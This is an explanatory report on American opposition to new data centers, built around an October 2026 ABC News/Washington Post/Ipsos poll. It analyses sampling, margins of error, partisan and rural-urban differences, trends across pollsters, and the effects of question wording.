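# American Opposition to New Data Centers: The October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos Poll and the Local Fights Behind It

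## What the October 2026 poll asked and found

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, 66% of American adults opposed building new data centers in the United States, and 72% opposed a new one in their own community. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed a local data center. The three organizations conducted the poll three weeks before the midterm elections for Congress, and ABC News reported the results on October 21 in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

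A data center is a building full of computers that stores data and runs online services, including artificial intelligence (AI). Companies have run small ones for decades, and the country has thousands, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, an Associated Press story. AI has added a larger kind, which the industry calls "hyperscale". To train an AI model, a developer runs calculations on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and it needs still more chips to answer users' requests afterwards. The chips need power and cooling, so companies put them together in very large buildings. The largest use as much electricity as a city. In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at the polling company Gallup, stressed how much land AI data centers cover. Ramakrishnan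 and Sanders cite a Pew Research Center analysis that found 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while most of the new ones are planned for rural areas.

### How Ipsos took the poll

Between October 9 and 13, 2026, Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults, of whom 2,032 were registered voters. The data-center results cover all the adults, so they describe the public rather than the electorate.

Everyone in the sample belonged to Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel whose members the company recruits by random selection and surveys repeatedly. Many online polls rely on volunteers, who may differ from people who would never sign up to take surveys. Pollsters who use volunteers also cannot calculate the chance that a given American would be in the sample, which the ordinary mathematics of sampling requires. Random recruitment gives Ipsos a basis for calculating it.

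Washington Post-Ipsos (2026), the published results of a July poll on the same panel, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Ipsos recruits members by home address. It gives members without internet access a tablet and internet service, and it pays members in points, usually worth about a dollar a survey. For the July poll, it invited 3,861 members, and 2,699 finished. Ipsos then dropped 51 interviews because the respondent had skipped at least half the questions or was among the fastest 1%. The 70% completion rate is good for a survey, but it doesn't count people who declined the original invitation to join the panel.

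Poll respondents never match the country exactly. In July, adults aged 60 and over made up 36.5% of respondents but only 31% of the adult population. Ipsos corrects for this by giving slightly less weight to answers from overrepresented groups and slightly more to answers from underrepresented ones. It weights by age and sex, race, education, region, income, language, party and 2024 presidential vote. Party and past vote are especially important here because Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do, so a sample with too many Democrats would exaggerate the opposition. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. If people who agree to join a panel are warier of big construction projects than others of the same age, party and education, that error stays in the results.

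Chance is easier to deal with. A poll's margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would normally move a result, and pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence. For a share *p* of *n* respondents, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √*d*

where *d*, the design effect, allows for the precision that a pollster loses through sample design and weighting. Pollsters normally set *p* at 50%, where the margin is widest. Ipsos calculated a design effect of 1.04 for the July poll. The same value reproduces both of the margins in ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), the official results document for October: 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 points for questions that only 1,271 to 1,274 people answered.

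Those smaller numbers come from half-sample questions, which pollsters ask a random half of the respondents so they can fit more topics into one interview. In October, for example, Ipsos asked everyone which party they trusted on the economy and immigration. It asked one half of the sample the same question about crime and schools, among other issues, and the other half about healthcare and taxes.

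ABC News paraphrased the two data-center questions instead of printing their wording. It also reported that several of the poll's questions went to half samples, but didn't say which ones. It is therefore unclear whether the same people answered both questions, or one half answered about the country and the other half about their community. If everyone answered both, the margin of error gives a range of 64% to 68% for the 66% result and 70% to 74% for the 72% result. If each question went to a half sample, both ranges widen by a little under a point in each direction.

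### Who opposed a data center in their community

ABC News published results on the local question by party, age and type of area.

| Group | Opposed a new data center in their community |
|---|---|
| All adults | 72% |
| Democrats | 81% |
| Independents | 76% |
| Republicans | 58% |
| Under 30 | 80% |
| 65 or older | 69% |
| Rural residents | 78% |
| Suburban residents | 72% |
| Urban residents | 69% |

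A majority of every group in the table is opposed, and ABC News reported the same of virtually all other major demographic groups. Smaller groups have larger margins of error, and ABC News did not give each group's size. The makeup of the July sample is a reasonable guide to those sizes. After weighting, 28% of adults in that sample were Democrats, 30% were Republicans and 42% were independents or gave no party. Combining October's three party results in those proportions gives 72%, the same as the published total.

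Before weighting, Republicans made up 32.5% of the July respondents, and the same share of October's sample would be about 830 people. The margin of error for Republicans would be 3.5 points if all of them answered the local question and about 5 points if half did. In both cases, 58% exceeds 50% by more than the margin of error, which supports the claim that most Republicans oppose a local data center. The 23-point difference between Democrats and Republicans is far too large to be due to chance.

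The 11-point age difference is also larger than its margin of error. If a sixth of the sample was under 30, as in July, and a quarter was 65 or older, the margin on the difference between the two groups would be about 6 points with the full sample and 9 points with half of it.

The differences by type of area are weaker. People outside metropolitan areas made up 13% of the July sample. If ABC's rural group was about that size, it had some 330 members and a margin of error of 5.5 points, or nearly 8 if only half the sample answered. The 6-point gap between rural and suburban residents could therefore be mostly chance, and the 9-point gap between rural and urban residents is reasonably reliable only if the whole sample answered. ABC News described rural opposition as only "slightly higher" and added that urban residents are much less likely to face construction near home. Few urban residents,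 69% of whom were opposed, expect a data center nearby, whereas many rural respondents may have had an actual proposal in mind when they answered.

### Who supported construction in the country

On the national question, 30% of adults supported new data centers. With 66% opposed, that leaves about 4% who took neither side.

Support was highest, at 53%, among MAGA Republicans, the roughly six in ten Republicans who identify with Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Trump has loudly advocated for data centers, arguing that they enrich the communities around them and help the United States beat China in AI. Even so, support among MAGA Republicans may not be a majority. The 53% is based on perhaps 500 respondents, so its margin of error is at least about 4.5 points, which is wide enough to include an even split.

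The same figures allow a rough estimate of support among other adults. If MAGA Republicans are about 18% of adults and 53% of them support construction, they account for just under 10 of the 30 points of national support. The other 82% of adults account for the remaining 20 points, so about one in four of them is in favor. MAGA Republicans are divided, but they are still roughly twice as likely as other adults to support new data centers.

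### Whether the gap between the two questions is real

Opposition was 6 points higher on the local question than on the national one. Whether that gap could be due to chance depends on which respondents answered each question.

Suppose first that Ipsos put the questions to separate halves of the sample. Each result then has its own margin of 2.8 points, and because the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

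√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0 points

A gap of 6 is 1.5 times that. If the public felt the same about both questions, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3 out of 1,000 polls.

If the same 2,545 people answered both questions, the comparison is sharper, because anyone who gave the same answer twice adds nothing to the gap. Only those who switched matter. Call the share who oppose only a local data center *b*, and the share who oppose only national construction *c*. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its margin is

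1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*) × √*d*

The margin is smaller when fewer people switch. If nobody opposes national construction while accepting a local data center, then *c* is zero, *b* is 6%, and the margin is a little under 1 point. If answers to the two questions were unrelated, *b* would be about 24%, *c* about 18%, and the margin about 2.5 points. The questions are so similar that real opinions are surely closer to the first case. Asking the same half of the sample both questions would multiply these margins by 1.4, but they would still be well below 6 points.

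The null result still fails after allowing for rounding. The published percentages are whole numbers, so the true gap in the sample could be as small as 5 points, which is still more than 4. Some Americans do seem to treat a data center in their own community differently from data centers in general, but without the exact wording it is hard to be sure that only the location changed between the questions. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found a wider gap, but it compared local opposition with the 51% who called new data centers bad for the country, and a person can think that without wanting to stop them.

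### Whether opponents only want the buildings elsewhere

People who want something built often accuse its opponents of a "not in my backyard" attitude. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist in Pennsylvania, used the phrase in Politico's *Poll* (2026) to describe how people turn against data centers as they learn about the water and power involved. Taken strictly, the charge is that opponents favor construction and its benefits in general and object only when it is near them.

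The two totals are enough to test this, even without knowing how any individual answered. In a group of 100 Americans who match the poll, 66 oppose construction nationally and 72 oppose a local data center. Even if all 34 people who do not oppose national construction object to a local data center, the other 38 local opponents must also be national opponents. So at least 38% of Americans oppose both (66 + 72 − 100 = 38). At most, 66% oppose both, in which case only 6 of the 100 people object to the local data center alone.

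The table gives both limits and an illustrative case between them, in which 5% of Americans oppose building data centers nationally but would accept one in their own community.

| | Least possible overlap | Illustrative case | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose both | 38% | 61% | 66% |
| Oppose only a local data center | 34% | 11% | 6% |
| Oppose only national construction | 28% | 5% | 0% |
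| Oppose neither | 0% | 23% | 28% |

The first column is arithmetically possible but hard to believe. It requires 28% of Americans to want no new data centers in the country but accept one in their own town. A few such people must exist, for instance in a place that badly needs the tax revenue, but surely not that many. It also requires every supporter of national construction to object to a local data center. The truth is probably much closer to the last column.

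Even in the first column, 38 of the 72 local opponents, or 53%, also oppose construction nationally. (If different halves of the sample answered the two questions, sampling error could lower this minimum to about half.) In the last column, the share is 92%. The backyard charge therefore does not describe most opponents. If 66% of Americans had *supported* construction nationally while 72% opposed it locally, as few as 6% might have opposed both, and wanting the data centers built elsewhere would have been the natural explanation.

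The charge fits at least 6% of Americans, who oppose a data center only when it is local. It probably fits best among the president's supporters. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quoted CNBC's finding that just 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, while 40% would oppose one. That support is far below the 53% of MAGA Republicans who support national construction in the ABC News poll. The two surveys differ in wording, and probably in whom they count as MAGA, so the gap is approximate. But many of these voters appear to support building data centers nationally while opposing them within 10 miles of their home.

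Supporters of construction can also fairly reply that consistent opponents may still be wrong. Opposing data centers everywhere avoids hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that data centers raise electricity bills or drain wells. If the country does need the computing power, broad opposition is a more serious obstacle than opposition to nearby sites alone. A developer can move a project away from people who object only to having it nearby, but the 66% who oppose new data centers anywhere in the United States would object to the new site too.

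## How opinion changed between 2025 and the end of 2026

In a survey that ended in March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Gallup found 71% opposed in interviews in early March. The 22-point gap reflects the answers people could give rather than a shift in opinion over a few weeks. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and about three in ten did, while almost everyone in Gallup's sample took a side.

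Several pollsters have now repeated their questions about data centers, and opposition rises in all of their series. A pollster can measure change only by repeating the same question to the same kind of sample, and the change must exceed the margin of error on the difference between the two results.

### The national question since March 2025

The national series that starts earliest is from the polling company Change Research. The company asked registered voters about building data centers across the United States, in their local area, and on property near their homes. The table gives the results from its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), with support first and opposition second.

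| Location | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | about 36% / 53% |
| Local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Property near home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

The December survey covered 1,520 voters and the April survey 2,702, with margins of error of 2.7 and 2 points. The margin of error for a change between the two is about 3.4 points, so the 11-point rise in national opposition is much larger than chance would explain. April's figures are approximate because Change Research used two descriptions of a data center. The two versions' results for national opposition differed by only 4 points, so the choice of description cannot explain the 39-point rise since March 2025.

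Local opposition also rose by 39 points, so it was 12 points above national opposition in both March 2025 and April 2026. Voters turned against construction anywhere as much as they turned against it nearby. If they had only learned that data centers are unpleasant to live near, local opposition should have risen more than national opposition.

Many of the new opponents had previously supported construction. In March 2025, 21% of voters took neither side on the national question. Even if all of them later became opponents, they would account for only 21 points of the 39-point rise in opposition. The other 18 must have come from former supporters, so roughly one voter in six switched from support to opposition in 13 months (ignoring sampling error and changes in who is registered). Their support may never have been firm, since Change Research notes that in early 2025 most voters had heard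 little or nothing about data centers in their own communities.

### Opposition to a local data center

Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate and energy news site Heatmap, has asked registered voters the same question four times: "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. Opposition rose to about 52% in February 2026. It then jumped to 71% in May, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Are Starting to Really Hate Data Centers*, and reached 75% in August.

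The August survey covered 2,045 voters, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year. Strong opposition reached 61%, according to Common Dreams, which also quoted Adam Carlson of Zenith Polls, who said he had never seen opinion on an issue shift so fast.

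Heatmap's results agree well with Change Research's but don't independently confirm them, because Embold Research, which conducts the Heatmap polls, is an arm of Change Research. If Change Research's methods attracted a growing share of angry respondents as the issue became more contentious, both series would exaggerate the rise. The other pollsters are therefore an important check, and they found smaller increases over shorter periods.

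Annenberg's second survey, of 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, 2026, put local opposition at 61%, up from 49% about four months earlier. Support fell from 21% to 14%. The survey company SSRS did the interviewing, mostly online, and the margin of error was 3.5 points. People's expectations of how AI would affect the country did not change significantly over the same months. In the spring, 42% expected a negative effect, and in the summer 39% did, so a general souring on AI does not explain the rise in opposition to data centers.

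Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a larger increase, though over a longer period. In December 2025, 42% opposed data centers in or near their community, compared with 63% in a July 2026 survey of 1,100 likely voters. Support fell only 6 points, from 33% to 27%, while the neutral group shrank from 25% to 10%, so here most of the new opponents could have been neutral before. Opposition rose 27 points among people with postgraduate degrees, to 79%, but only 9 points among those with a high school degree, to 37%.

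Opinion moved less in the Economist/YouGov polls, which cover only the summer of 2026. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that in the earlier poll, 60% opposed a data center in their community and 48% called new data centers bad for the country. That poll ran from May 29 to June 1, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). Three months later, YouGov found that nearly two-thirds opposed a data center in their community and 51% thought construction was bad for the country. The 3-point change on the second question could easily be chance.

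The rise in Heatmap's series also slowed over the summer, to 4 points between May and August from 19 or 20 in the previous three months. Perhaps most of the people who could easily be persuaded had already changed their minds by then.

### Virginia since 2023

Virginia has hundreds of data centers densely clustered outside Washington, D.C., so many of its voters have lived near them for years. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them* (Halper, Clement and colleagues) reported that 69% of the state's voters would have been comfortable with a new data center in their community in 2023, but only 35% by March 2026.

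The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School conducted both polls. For the second, they drew 1,101 registered voters at random from a statewide database, and live callers interviewed 78% of them by telephone. The margin of error was 3.4 points. Embold uses a very different method, inviting people by text message to answer online, but both pollsters found a steep drop in support. In the Post-Schar School polls, support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs also fell, from 61% to 37%.

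Two polls three years apart cannot show when Virginians changed their minds. Change Research's national results suggest that much of the decline came after early 2025, but Virginians may have changed their minds sooner than other Americans because they had more construction to react to.

### What people believe data centers do

Pew Research Center asked whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for several things in January 2026 (8,512 adults) and again between July 20 and August 9 (10,548 adults). In January it put the question only to people who had heard at least a little about data centers, three-quarters of the public, and Pew Research Center (2026) reported the results as percentages of that group. Kennedy (2026), in *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment*, recalculated them as percentages of all adults.

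| "Mostly bad" for | January, people who had heard of data centers | January, all adults | August, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 53% | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 40% | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 20% | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 16% | 12% | 21% |

The last two columns are the like-for-like comparison, and every item rose by 9 to 19 points between them. January's original figures are almost the same as August's on the environment and energy costs, but the two sets are not directly comparable.

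Growing awareness probably explains part of the rise in criticism, but people who already knew about data centers must also have become more critical, unless those who learned of them later were much harsher. If nobody had changed their mind and the newly aware had reached the same verdict as everyone else, the August figures could not have exceeded the first column, and could have equaled it only if every American had heard of data centers by then. Kennedy reports that many were still unfamiliar with them or unsure, yet the August figures match or exceed the first column on every item, and exceed it by 9 points on quality of life.

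### Where the October poll falls

Gallup has no trend data yet because it first asked about data centers in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 48% of Americans were strongly opposed in that survey. Another 23% were somewhat opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), and 7% were strongly in favor, according to The Washington Times. Gallup's result is still a useful comparison for October's 72%, as are the most recent results from the other pollsters. The table includes the October CNBC poll reported by Political Wire and the latest poll from Politico.

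| Poll in 2026 | Location | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro, August | Near where you live | 75% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Own community | 72% |
| Gallup, March | Local area | 71% |
| YouGov, August | Own community | Nearly two-thirds |
| Emerson College Polling, July | In or near own community | 63% |
| CNBC, October | Within 10 miles of home | 63% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Own area | 61% |
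| Politico, October | Within three miles of home | 50% |

The October result is near the top of the range but in line with Gallup's and Heatmap's. Much of the spread comes from differences in how many people took neither side, which ranged from 2% in Gallup's poll to about a quarter in the Annenberg and CNBC polls. Opposition in the CNBC poll was 9 points lower than in ABC's, but only 13% were in favor, so opponents still outnumbered supporters by almost five to one.

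The table does not show how opinion has moved since the summer. October's 72% is lower than Heatmap's 75% in August, but the two polls were run by different pollsters and asked different questions, so the difference is not evidence that opposition had peaked.

### Whether the issue is becoming partisan

Politico's polls are the best evidence that opposition has grown. Opposition to a data center within three miles of the respondent's home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July and 50% in October. Politico treats the results as one series, although it credits the first two polls to Public First and the third to PF Global, both based in London.

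Opposition grew in both parties but much faster among Democrats, according to Long and Blaeser (2026) in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, it rose from 33% in January to 53% in July, btw.media reported. Harris voters were 5 points more opposed than the public as a whole in January and 12 points more opposed in July.

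Support also fell among Trump voters, from 45% to 34%, and in July 33% of them were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026). The same share of Harris voters had been opposed in January.

The party difference in Virginia is new. Halper and colleagues found that the share of Democrats who would be comfortable with a local data center fell by 44 points, to 28%, so it must have been 72% in 2023, slightly above the statewide figure of 69%. By 2026, Democrats were 7 points below the state as a whole. Comfort also fell among other voters, by somewhat under 30 points if Democrats make up 35% to 40% of Virginia's electorate.

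The head of the Marquette Law School poll, however, called the backlash against data centers unusually bipartisan, and Mathis (2026), in *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*, wrote that it does not divide easily along party lines.

Heatmap's results support that view. In February 2026, supporters minus opponents came to −8 points among Republicans in cities and suburbs and −20 among rural Republicans, so the figure for all Republicans was between the two. By August it was −43, a fall of at least 23 points in six months. Republicans were the least opposed group in August, with Democrats at −75 and independents at −65.

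Opinion on data centers can be both bipartisan and polarized. In several polls, including October's, most Republicans and most Democrats are on the same side, but the gap between the parties can still grow if both move in the same direction and one moves faster. Republicans have also turned against data centers, but more slowly than Democrats. On a typical partisan issue, Republicans would have rallied to data centers as Democrats turned against them, especially with Trump promoting construction.

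The gap between the parties may no longer be growing. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Change Research found that national support fell from 56% to about 50% among Republicans and from 33% to about 24% among Democrats. The gap was 23 points in December and between 23 and 29 in April, so it widened modestly at most. Democrats also have little room left to become more opposed. In the CNBC poll, 80% of them opposed a nearby data center and only 4% supported one, so if Republicans keep turning against construction, the gap will have to narrow.

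Party loyalty may make Republicans slower to reject data centers if they come to see construction as their own party's cause. Politico found in October that nearly half of Americans saw Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38% in January, and 44% saw Democrats as the party that would stop local development.

### After the election

Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* covers a survey of 1,045 likely voters conducted between November 15 and 17, about two weeks after the midterms. In it, 57% opposed a data center in their community, including 38% who strongly opposed it, and 35% supported one. In July, Rasmussen had found 52% opposed.

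Rasmussen found 57% opposition in November, up from 52% in July. The November poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If July's was the same, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the 5-point rise is only just distinguishable from chance. The two polls are better evidence that opposition did not fall after the campaign advertising ended. November's 57% is well below the 72% in the October poll, but Rasmussen was already getting lower figures before the election. In July, when it found 52%, Emerson found 63%. Rasmussen also finds far more *strong* support for a local data center, at 16% in November, four times the share Heatmap found in August.

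## How wording and unfamiliarity affect the results

In May 2026, three pollsters asked registered voters about a data center near their home or in their community and got very different answers. Heatmap found 71% opposed. RMG Research found 40% opposed and 49% in favor, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports a poll by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI labs, in which 34% were opposed and 38% in favor. Opinion was changing quickly that spring, but not by 30 points in a few weeks. The RMG and Milltown polls' margins of error, about 3 points, were also too small to explain the gap, so the pollsters must have asked different questions or reached different people.

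### How the question describes a data center

RMG told respondents what a data center is before asking about one. Gallup, in March, told them only what it would be for.

| | RMG Research, May 2026 | Gallup, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Houses computers that "power high-speed internet" for remote work, education, telehealth, streaming, social media and smartphones | None |
| Question | "Would you favor or oppose a new data center being built in your community?" | Whether people favor or oppose building "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology" |
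| In favor | 49% | 27% |
| Opposed | 40% | 71% |
| Not sure or no opinion | 11% | 2% |

RMG's description is accurate but one-sided. It lists services most people use but omits AI and the demands for power, water and land that worry opponents. Napolitan News Service (2026), which paid for the poll, presented the 49% as the view of voters "informed about the simple functions" of a data center. But RMG did not tell them about the drawbacks, so the result is better evidence of how a favorable introduction can affect answers than of what well-informed voters would think.

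Gallup's question may instead encourage opposition, since it ties the data center to a technology that many Americans distrust. But the format alone doesn't explain the 71% opposition. Gallup uses parallel wording to ask about nuclear power plants, and Jones reported that only 53% opposed one in the same survey.

RMG also asked a more balanced question. Respondents split 41% to 42% between a candidate who would ban new data centers because of their energy and water use and one who would build them for the jobs and tax revenue. That is a good result for supporters of construction, but respondents had just heard the favorable description, and someone can oppose a local data center without wanting a ban.

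Adding a condition to the question can change the answers even more. Global Strategy Group's *New Poll Results* (2026), a memo to the climate coalition America Is All In, covers an April survey in which 35% supported a data center in their community and 44% opposed one. When the question specified clean energy instead of fossil fuels, supporters outnumbered opponents by 31 points. When it specified new gas or diesel generators next to the building, opponents led by 18. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) also reports a net shift of 31 points toward support after voters learned that modern data centers recycle water.

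Both organizations were testing messages, but residents in a real dispute would also hear counterarguments and might doubt that a developer would keep its promises. Still, swings this large suggest that much of the opposition depends on what people expect a data center to do, and that some opponents would accept one if they believed it wouldn't cause the harm they expect.

### Whether the question mentions AI

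Comparing different pollsters' results cannot isolate the effect of a single phrase. Change Research avoided that problem in April 2026 by testing two versions of its question in the same survey. One said that data centers power technologies such as AI, and the other described them as facilities for storing information and processing data.

National opposition was 55% in the version of the question that named AI and 51% in the version that didn't, while support was 35% and 37%, respectively. If half of the 2,702 respondents saw each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the 4-point gap in opposition may be due to chance. Answers about local construction differed very little between the versions.

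The fact that Gallup mentioned AI and RMG didn't therefore probably explains little of the gap between Gallup's 71% and RMG's 40%. The benefits that RMG listed are a more likely reason. Many voters may also have already connected data centers with AI by April 2026, in which case leaving the word out would change little.

Rasmussen's wording also counts against a large effect. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that the June survey's introduction described "massive data centers" that the computer industry needs to meet demand from AI. Yet only 52% were opposed, and *Data Centers* (2026) put support at 39%, among the highest figures of the summer. Perhaps "needed" influenced respondents more than "massive" did.

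### Whether people can decline to take a side

Two pollsters surveyed registered voters about local data centers at almost the same time in December 2025. Change Research found 36% in support and 52% opposed. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found 36% in support, 32% opposed and 32% unsure (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). Support was the same in both polls, so the 20-point difference in opposition matches a 20-point difference in the share who took no side.

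The same effect complicates comparisons with October's 72% opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 61% were opposed, 14% were in favor and 25% chose neither. To match the 72%, 11 of those 25 points would have to go to opposition and the other 14 to support. The neutral group would then be 44% opposed, compared with 81% of people who took a side. That gap is plausible, since people with mild views are the most likely to choose a middle answer.

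The calculation is rough. Sampling error alone could put the share of opponents in the neutral group anywhere from about 28% to 60%. Opposition may also have grown between July and October. Annenberg asked adult citizens about their "area", while the October poll asked all adults about their community. ABC News did not report how many people took neither side on the local question. If it was 4%, as on the national question, only 10 of Annenberg's 25 points would go to support.

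The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) allows a closer comparison, because its wording was nearly identical to Gallup's except for an added "no opinion" choice. About 65% of some 3,200 adults were opposed and fewer than 20% were in favor. Opposition was less than a tenth lower than in Gallup's poll, while support was more than a quarter lower. Some of the 27% who favored a data center in Gallup's poll may therefore have had no real opinion. However, the surveys were three months apart, so growing opposition could also explain the lower support.

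The last column of this table leaves out everyone who took no side, which makes the polls easier to compare. It shows opponents as a share of opponents and supporters combined. Politico's July figures come from btw.media.

| Poll in 2026 | Opposed | In favor | Neither | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, October | 63% | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
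| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Change Research, April | 65% | 25–26% | 9–10% | 72% |
| Emerson, July | 63% | 27% | 10% | 70% |
| Politico, July | 41% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Rasmussen, June | 52% | 39% | 9% | 57% |
| Global Strategy Group, April | 44% | 35% | 22% | 56% |
| Milltown Partners, May | 34% | 38% | 28% | 47% |
| RMG Research, May | 40% | 49% | 11% | 45% |

Annenberg's spring survey comes out at 70% on the same measure, so the neutral answer accounts for nearly all of the survey's 22-point gap with Gallup. The neutral answer also explains part of Politico's low figure, but it cannot explain why opponents barely outnumbered supporters in the Global Strategy Group poll or why supporters slightly outnumbered opponents in Milltown's.

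Milltown's respondents supported a moratorium, a temporary ban on building new data centers, by 49% to 16%. Only 34% opposed a data center near home, so at least 15% supported the moratorium without opposing a local data center.

### How close the data center would be

In Change Research's April survey, opposition was 8 or 9 points higher when people were asked about a data center on property near their home than when they were asked about one in their local area.

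Across October's polls, the order is reversed. Politico asked about a data center three miles from home and found the least opposition, CNBC asked about 10 miles and found more, and the ABC News poll asked about the respondent's own community and found the most. The polls differed in how many people took a side, and those differences outweigh the effect of distance. People surely don't object more to a data center because it is farther away, so ranking the polls by the number of miles in the question would be misleading.

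"Your community" is also vague. A rural respondent may picture a site 15 miles away, and a city dweller one a few blocks away.

A February survey by Blue Rose Research, reported in Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), asked about building data centers near areas where people live. It found that 52% would not support this, and another 8% had no general objection but would not support a data center in their own community. The combined 60% is not directly comparable with the other figures, because declining to support something is weaker than opposing it.

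### Who answers the poll

Whether a pollster interviews adults, registered voters or likely voters seems to matter little. In the summer, Annenberg's result for adult citizens was within 2 points of Emerson's for likely voters, but results among registered voters alone ranged from Milltown's 34% in May to Heatmap's 75% in August.

How pollsters find respondents may matter more. Milltown, Global Strategy Group and Navigator all used online panels and found low opposition. Heatmap's pollster invites voters by text message. People who regularly take surveys may give milder answers than people who respond to a text about a subject they care about, which would lower measured opposition in online panels and raise it in text-message polls.

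But online recruitment cannot be the whole explanation. YouGov also uses a panel of volunteers, and its June poll for CBS News found that opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, according to *CBS poll* (Miller, 2026), a post on an Illinois politics site. SurveyMonkey, another online pollster, found 69% opposed to one near home, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Gallup and the October poll both used random samples and also found around seven in ten opposed. Their results deserve more weight than the low ones, though nobody has yet shown exactly why Milltown's and Global Strategy Group's numbers were so different.

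### Whether people know what they are judging

Supporters of construction can argue that the public is judging something it hardly knows. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few Americans claimed to know a lot about data centers. In Navigator's December poll, a majority had heard little or nothing about new data centers. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reported on an early-2026 Politico poll in which many people admitted knowing little and views changed noticeably when the question linked data centers to President Trump. If opinion depends that much on whether a politician is mentioned, it may have little to do with the data centers themselves.

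Personal experience with data centers is also rare. Axios reported that only 8% of opponents in the Milltown poll knew of one near their home. Others may live near one without knowing it, so this doesn't show that only 8% of opponents live near one, as Bove (2026) concluded in a Fortune story, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*. Bove also reported that 23% of all respondents thought there might be one near their home, including 8% who were sure, so opponents were no less likely than respondents overall to know of one.

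Many people do not know whether they live near a data center. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew analysis, calculated that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating one. That is 15 points more than the share in the Milltown poll who thought one might be near home, although some people may not count five miles as near. *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents in a February poll of 62 competitive congressional districts did not know where their local data centers were.

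Existing data centers that neighbors never notice support the industry's case, but they are weaker evidence about new ones, which are often much larger.

The usual reply to the unfamiliarity argument is that opposition grew as attention grew. In Pew's January survey, people who had heard more about data centers viewed them more harshly, the opposite of what would be expected if people objected only because data centers were unfamiliar. Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* that 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centers and 50% a little. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% called data centers mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The same pattern held for quality of life nearby (51% and 35%) and even for local jobs (26% and 16%).

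CBS's poll appears to contradict this. Miller quotes its finding that the less people felt they knew, the less likely they were to favor a local data center. Both results can be true because people who know little often have no opinion, and as they learn more, some become supporters and others become critics. Pew did find that people who had heard a lot were less likely to be unsure.

People who have heard a lot about data centers aren't necessarily well informed about them. News coverage often concerns protests and rising bills, so the people who follow it most closely may have absorbed more criticism. The Pew results show that unfamiliarity doesn't account for the opposition, but not that the critics' beliefs are correct.

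### Whether people who live near data centers differ

Seets and Radde found that people living near an existing or planned data center had similar views to everyone else about the effects of data centers on the environment, energy costs and local jobs. This matters because people who live near data centers have the best opportunity to judge them. They were also no more likely than others to have heard of data centers. Global Strategy Group found the same general pattern in counties that already have data centers and in counties where companies plan to build them.

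This result is hard to reconcile with critics' fears that data centers seriously harm their neighbors, who should then be angrier, or with developers' frequent hope that people grow calmer with experience. But five miles is too far, and a county too large, for either survey to rule out strong reactions among the few people who live next door to a data center.

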